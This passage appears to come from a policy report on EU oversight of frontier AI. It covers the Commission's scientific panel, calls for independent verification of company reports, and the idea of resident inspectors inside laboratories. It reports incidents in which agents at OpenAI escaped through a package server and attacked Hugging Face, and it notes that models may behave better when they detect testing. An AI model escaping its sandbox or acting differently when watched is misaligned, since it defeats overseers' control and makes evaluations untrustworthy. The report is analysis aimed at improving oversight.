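The European Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities, and no country has more than three members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to the Commission.

Several members know the cases of 2026 unusually well. Hjalmar Wijk took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald helped write the code's safety chapter. Such experience helps a small regulator decide what to ask. It can also create conflicts of interest, so the rules, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, require members to publish declarations of their interests. Before appointing a member to evaluate an OpenAI model, the Commission would have to consider any recent contract between that person and the company.

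On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Afterwards, the panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This was simpler than the formal route, which requires the panel to justify a request of its own.

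The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed the members on its first enforcement actions, and they planned their work on subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert, the formal warning that would oblige the AI Office to consider using its powers. Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding its priorities in most fields, though it had already influenced the most important questions the office had sent. Its members have other jobs, and national authorities can also ask for their help, so they cannot make up for a shortage of full-time staff.

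### Independent verification

The requests of 2026 share a weakness with the voluntary promises, which is that the company still writes the answers. Fines make it riskier to give false answers, but officials with no other source of information may not recognise them. Several groups have therefore called for outsiders to check what companies report.

In September the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel member Qinghua Lu pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. She wanted similar assurance for AI, covering both the model and the system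 around it. The agents' escape supports her view, because they got out through an ordinary package server, a route that a test of the model alone would have missed.

Lu also acknowledged that these methods may not be enough as agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which an aircraft under inspection cannot do. Companies object, more practically, that every outsider with deep access is another person from whom someone could steal the model. Cost is a weaker objection for firms of this size, but it would matter to a small developer just above the compute threshold.

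Verification also needs a standard. Accountants have settled rules for checking a company's books, but there are no agreed rules for how isolated a sandbox must be, or how many failed attempts prove that an agent cannot escape. Without such rules, two honest evaluators could examine the same laboratory and reach opposite conclusions. They could still verify simple facts, such as whether the monitoring was on, how many incidents the company recorded, and when its managers learned of them. Those facts would have resolved much of the uncertainty about the break-ins of 2026.

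### Officials inside the laboratories

A more ambitious form of verification would be to station EU officials inside the laboratories, as the proposed SAFE AI Act would station American evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, where they can watch daily work instead of relying on reports.

The implementing regulation partly provides for this, because testers can get internal access and everything that employees can use, but only for a particular evaluation. The AI Act gives the Commission no right to enter a company's offices, so a permanent team would need either the company's consent or a new law. Even a new law would not let EU officials exercise public powers in California, where the main American laboratories are, without American permission. The US government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's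 models that summer, and it might not welcome European inspectors with even more access.

Resident officials can also grow too close to the people they supervise. They eat in the same canteen, depend on the company's engineers for explanations and may hope for a job there later. The usual remedy is to rotate them, which requires more staff. Even without rotation, two officials at each of five companies would take up more than a quarter of the unit's 36 people.

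The events at OpenAI give some idea of what such a team could achieve. One of the company's teams had noticed the agents' activity six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An official on the premises might have heard about it and asked why the tests were still running. But the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the server failure in July were also on the premises, and they did not understand what the agents had been doing. A resident official would need access to the agents' transcripts, the technical skill to read them, and the authority to have a test stopped.
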